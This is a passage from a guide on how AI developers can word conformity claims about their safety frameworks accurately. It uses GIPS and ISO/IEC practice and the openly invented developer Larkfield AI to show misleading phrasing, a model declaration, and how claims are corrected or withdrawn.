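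"Aligned with" needs a qualifier because there is no agreed threshold for how similar a framework must be to a standard. According to Finance Train's *GIPS*, a training page, investment firms may not describe their calculation method as "in accordance", "in compliance" or "consistent" with GIPS. The rule stops a firm from using the standard's reputation to promote one calculation. A developer can avoid the problem by listing how its framework differs from the standard, or by writing "informed by" if it has never compared the two.

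Saying that a framework "meets" a standard sounds like a plain fact and doesn't show who made the judgement. It also suggests that the framework meets every part of the standard. "We assess that version 3.1 meets clauses 1 to 11" avoids both problems.

"Compliant" can refer to a law or a voluntary standard. If a developer calls its framework compliant with a law, readers may think a regulator has agreed, when the company only has its lawyers' opinion. "We believe that our framework complies with SB 53" is better. GIPS prescribes a similarly careful sentence for investment firms. As ACA Global, a consultancy, quotes it, the firm "claims compliance with the Global Investment Performance Standards", and a verified firm adds the dates of the periods that the verifier covered. "Claims" makes clear that the judgement is the firm's own, though it may sound slightly defensive in an advertisement.

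(Even standards bodies are careless about these words. In part 1, ISO/IEC deprecate "self-certification", as the IAF does, yet on BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17050-1:2010 Conformity assessment* (2010), a sales page for the British edition, BSI uses "self-certify" to describe what a manufacturer can do with it.)

### A worked example

Larkfield AI is an invented developer with four things to report:

- An accredited certifier has certified the management system for its customer service against ISO/IEC 42001. The teams that train and evaluate models are outside the scope.
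- It has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- A government institute has tested one of its models, Lark 4, for cyber capabilities.
- Its staff have compared its framework with S:2026, an invented standard for frontier safety frameworks, and found that it meets 46 of 50 clauses.

Its press office writes, "Larkfield AI's government-tested safety framework is certified to international standards and complies with EU rules." Each phrase has some connection to the facts, but the sentence misleads on all five parts of a claim.

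| Part | What a reader could conclude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Outside bodies have judged the framework | Only Larkfield's staff have judged it |
| Object | The certificate and the test concern the framework | The certificate covers a management system, and the institute tested a model |
| Requirements | The framework meets several standards in full and all the relevant EU rules | The framework misses four clauses of the one standard Larkfield compared it with, and signing the code was a promise |
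| Evidence | The framework passed a government test | The institute measured a model's cyber capabilities and set no pass mark |
| Legal effect | An authority has cleared the framework | No authority has made a decision about it |

An accurate short version would be:

> We have compared version 3.1 of our AI safety framework with S:2026 and assess that it meets 46 of the 50 clauses. Our declaration lists the other four. This is our own assessment, and no public authority has approved the framework.

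The certificate, the signature and the test are absent because none of them is evidence that the framework meets S:2026. Larkfield can announce them separately, or include them in the full declaration if it gives each its own object:

> **Declaration of conformity with 46 clauses of S:2026**
>
> Number: 2026-03
>
> Issuer: Larkfield AI Ltd, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds, United Kingdom
>
> Object: The text of the Larkfield AI Safety Framework, version 3.1, dated 14 September 2026. The framework applies to Lark 4 and to later models that Larkfield AI Ltd trains. It does not apply to Lark 3, which our subsidiary Larkfield Cloud Ltd still sells.
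>
> Statement: We declare that this text conforms to clauses 1 to 11, 13 to 22, 24 to 30, 32 to 43 and 45 to 50 of S:2026, *Frontier AI safety frameworks*, first edition.
>
> Exceptions: The text does not meet clause 12 (outside testing of models that only our staff use), clause 23 (a numerical limit on acceptable risk), clause 31 (a person outside the product teams who can stop a training run) or clause 44 (a yearly outside audit). We intend to meet clause 31 by March 2027. We have no date for the others.
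>
> Evidence: Two members of our risk team compared the text with every clause between 21 September and 9 October 2026. Our head of internal audit reviewed their work. None of the three helped to write the framework. We publish their table of results with this declaration.
>
> Not covered: This declaration does not say whether we have followed the framework or whether our models are safe.
>
> Other assessments: Certifier C, accredited by accreditor A, has certified the management system for our customer service against ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (certificate 5512, valid until 11 March 2029). We signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 2 February 2026. Institute I tested Lark 4 for cyber capabilities in August 2026 and published the results. Neither C nor I assessed this framework.
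>
> Official status on 20 October 2026: This declaration is our own judgement. California law requires us to publish a safety framework, and the EU code that we signed commits us to having one. Neither requires an authority to approve it. No public authority has approved, certified or endorsed version 3.1. We have sent it to the EU's AI Office, as the code requires, and have received no decision about it.
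>
> Validity: Until 20 October 2027, or until a new version replaces version 3.1 or a new edition replaces S:2026, if that happens sooner. We will suspend this declaration if we learn that the text may not conform.
>
> Signed for Larkfield AI Ltd in Leeds on 20 October 2026: A. Moreau, chief safety officer

The paragraph on other assessments follows a rule in part 1 that references to assessment results must not misrepresent their applicability or mislead the recipient. Placing the institute's test beside the statement of conformity would be an especially easy way to misuse the test.

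Larkfield should avoid calling its framework "92% conformant", since a reader would learn more from the four titles than from the percentage. The percentage gives every clause equal weight, but the clauses requiring a numerical limit on risk and a person who can stop a training run may matter more than a dozen clauses about record-keeping.

Some standards would not permit this declaration. CFA Institute requires an investment firm to meet every applicable GIPS requirement, normally for at least five years, before it claims compliance. Firms may not claim compliance "except for" a few points. This rule gives them a strong reason to meet the remaining requirements and keeps the claim simple enough for investors to compare. A similar rule in S:2026 would prevent Larkfield from claiming conformity and might make it less willing to publish the four gaps. Larkfield should check whether S:2026 prohibits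 partial claims. If it does, Larkfield can still publish the comparison as an assessment with four unmet clauses, but should not call it a declaration of conformity.

### Drafting a no-approval statement

The official-status paragraph first states whose judgement the declaration is. It then explains what California law and the EU code require, because the experiments on drug and supplement labels suggest that a short explanation works better than a bare denial. It names the AI Office only because Larkfield has sent the document there. An uninvolved agency shouldn't be named, since naming it might suggest that it was involved.

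For most purposes, a developer can use a shorter form:

> This is our own assessment. No public authority has approved, certified or endorsed version 3.1 of this framework.

This statement belongs on the framework's first page and beside every conformity claim, in the same size of type. Putting it on a separate legal page would satisfy the company's lawyers more than it would help readers. In a press release, it should be in the same paragraph as the claim, because a journalist may copy only that paragraph.

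Larkfield has to change a misleading headline such as "Larkfield's AI certified safe", because the statement can't correct it. Many people will read only the headline, and others will read the rest with it in mind. CFA Institute gives investment firms the same warning: "Disclosure, however, does not necessarily prevent information from being false or misleading."

The statement "No public authority has approved this framework" can also mislead on its own. Suppose regulator R examines version 3.1 and tells Larkfield that section 5, on cyberattacks, is inadequate. The statement would still be true but would suggest that no authority had examined the framework. Larkfield should replace it with the decision: "On 3 March 2027, regulator R found section 5 of this framework inadequate." It should also report the exact decision if R approves section 5 alone, because a general denial would then be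 false and "approved by R" would claim too much. The statement therefore needs a date, and somebody at Larkfield has to check it whenever an authority writes to the company.

### Are precise claims too long for public use?

Most readers probably won't read a page of clause numbers, and they don't need to if the short version is accurate. Larkfield's short version is three sentences long. A headline can be shorter still, such as "Larkfield publishes a check of its safety framework against S:2026".

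*GIPS® Advertising Guidelines for Firms*, a software vendor's summary, explains that an investment firm can use a short compliance statement in an advertisement but must still give every prospective client the full report. An AI developer could similarly link each short claim to its declaration. If a format, such as a badge or a six-word slogan, has no room for an accurate claim, the developer should leave the claim out.

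The objection is right that precise wording has a commercial disadvantage. A rival that advertises "certified safe AI" will probably get more attention than a company that reports meeting 46 of 50 clauses, and regulators may take years to stop the advertising. A developer may still prefer precision because large customers will ask what its certificate covers, and because a vague claim can cause legal trouble later. These reasons might not persuade a company that cares only about short-term sales.

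### Is a self-declaration worth anything without an outside check?

A developer chooses its own assessors, can pay them bonuses, and may have picked the standard because its framework already met most of the requirements. Sceptics conclude that a self-declaration is just advertising in a more official format.

This goes too far for claims about the text of a framework, because anyone with a copy of the standard can compare Larkfield's published framework with clause 17 and say publicly that Larkfield got it wrong. The declaration makes this easy by identifying the version and the clauses, which gives critics much more to disprove than a vague claim of alignment would. It also names a person responsible for the answer, and in it the company admits four gaps.

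The sceptics are largely right about claims that concern conduct, which outsiders mostly can't check. An employee who wants to keep their job may be slow to record that Larkfield skipped an evaluation. Larkfield's own declaration still has some value, because a false one could expose the company to legal action. But for severe risks, a reader shouldn't rely on it heavily until an outsider has seen the records.

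Outside checks also tend to start from a declaration. A GIPS verifier examines a firm's claim of compliance, and unverified firms can also claim compliance, in different words. An auditor examining Larkfield would have 46 specific assertions to test instead of having to work out what the company meant by "aligned".

### Correcting and withdrawing a claim

The issuer of a declaration is responsible for maintaining, suspending and withdrawing it. ISO/IEC require procedures for re-evaluating a declaration when the object's design or specification changes significantly, when the standard changes, when the supplier's ownership or management structure changes (if relevant), and when information suggests that the object may no longer conform.

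If Larkfield replaces version 3.1 of its framework with version 3.2, the old declaration ends. Comparing the new version with S:2026 may take longer than the 30 days SB 53 allows for publishing it, so Larkfield can publish version 3.2 with the sentence "We have not yet assessed this version against S:2026." It should not reuse the result for version 3.1 on the assumption that the changes were small.

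If the framework's text is unchanged when Larkfield releases Lark 5, the declaration about the text can stand. The institute's test result applies only to Lark 4, so Larkfield must not move it to the page for Lark 5.

A new edition of the standard does not make "conforms to S:2026" false, but readers will probably assume that a company cites the current edition. Larkfield's declaration avoids this problem by expiring when a new edition appears. A developer that keeps an older declaration in force should say that a newer edition exists and whether it has compared its framework with that edition.

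The outside facts in a declaration can change too. If Certifier C suspends the management system certificate, Larkfield has to correct the line about it, even though Larkfield's comparison with S:2026 is unaffected.

Errors are harder to handle, because the company may disagree with whoever reports one. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* covers the case where a verifier concludes that an investment firm does not comply. If the firm agrees, it must notify CFA Institute and stop claiming compliance until it has resolved the issues. If it disagrees, it can continue to claim compliance but must not use the wording for verified firms. Larkfield could adopt a similar rule. If an outside reviewer found that the framework failed clause 9 and Larkfield agreed, it would suspend the declaration and issue a new one for 45 clauses. If it disagreed, it could keep its assessment but should publish the reviewer's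 objection beside it.

A company that withdraws a claim has to withdraw it everywhere it was made. CFA Institute forbids a firm that no longer complies from citing its past compliance, whether in conversation, in an advertisement or in reply to a client's questionnaire. An AI developer's withdrawn claim is most likely to remain in sales presentations and old tender documents. Larkfield should keep a list of where it has used the claim and write to customers who received it.

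The company should also leave the old declaration online, marked as withdrawn, with the date and the reason. METR's example framework links to its previous version, so readers can see that METR made its caveat blunter between August and November 2025. The August caveat said mildly that the text did not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. If METR had deleted that version, someone who had relied on it could not easily have learned that the caveat had changed.
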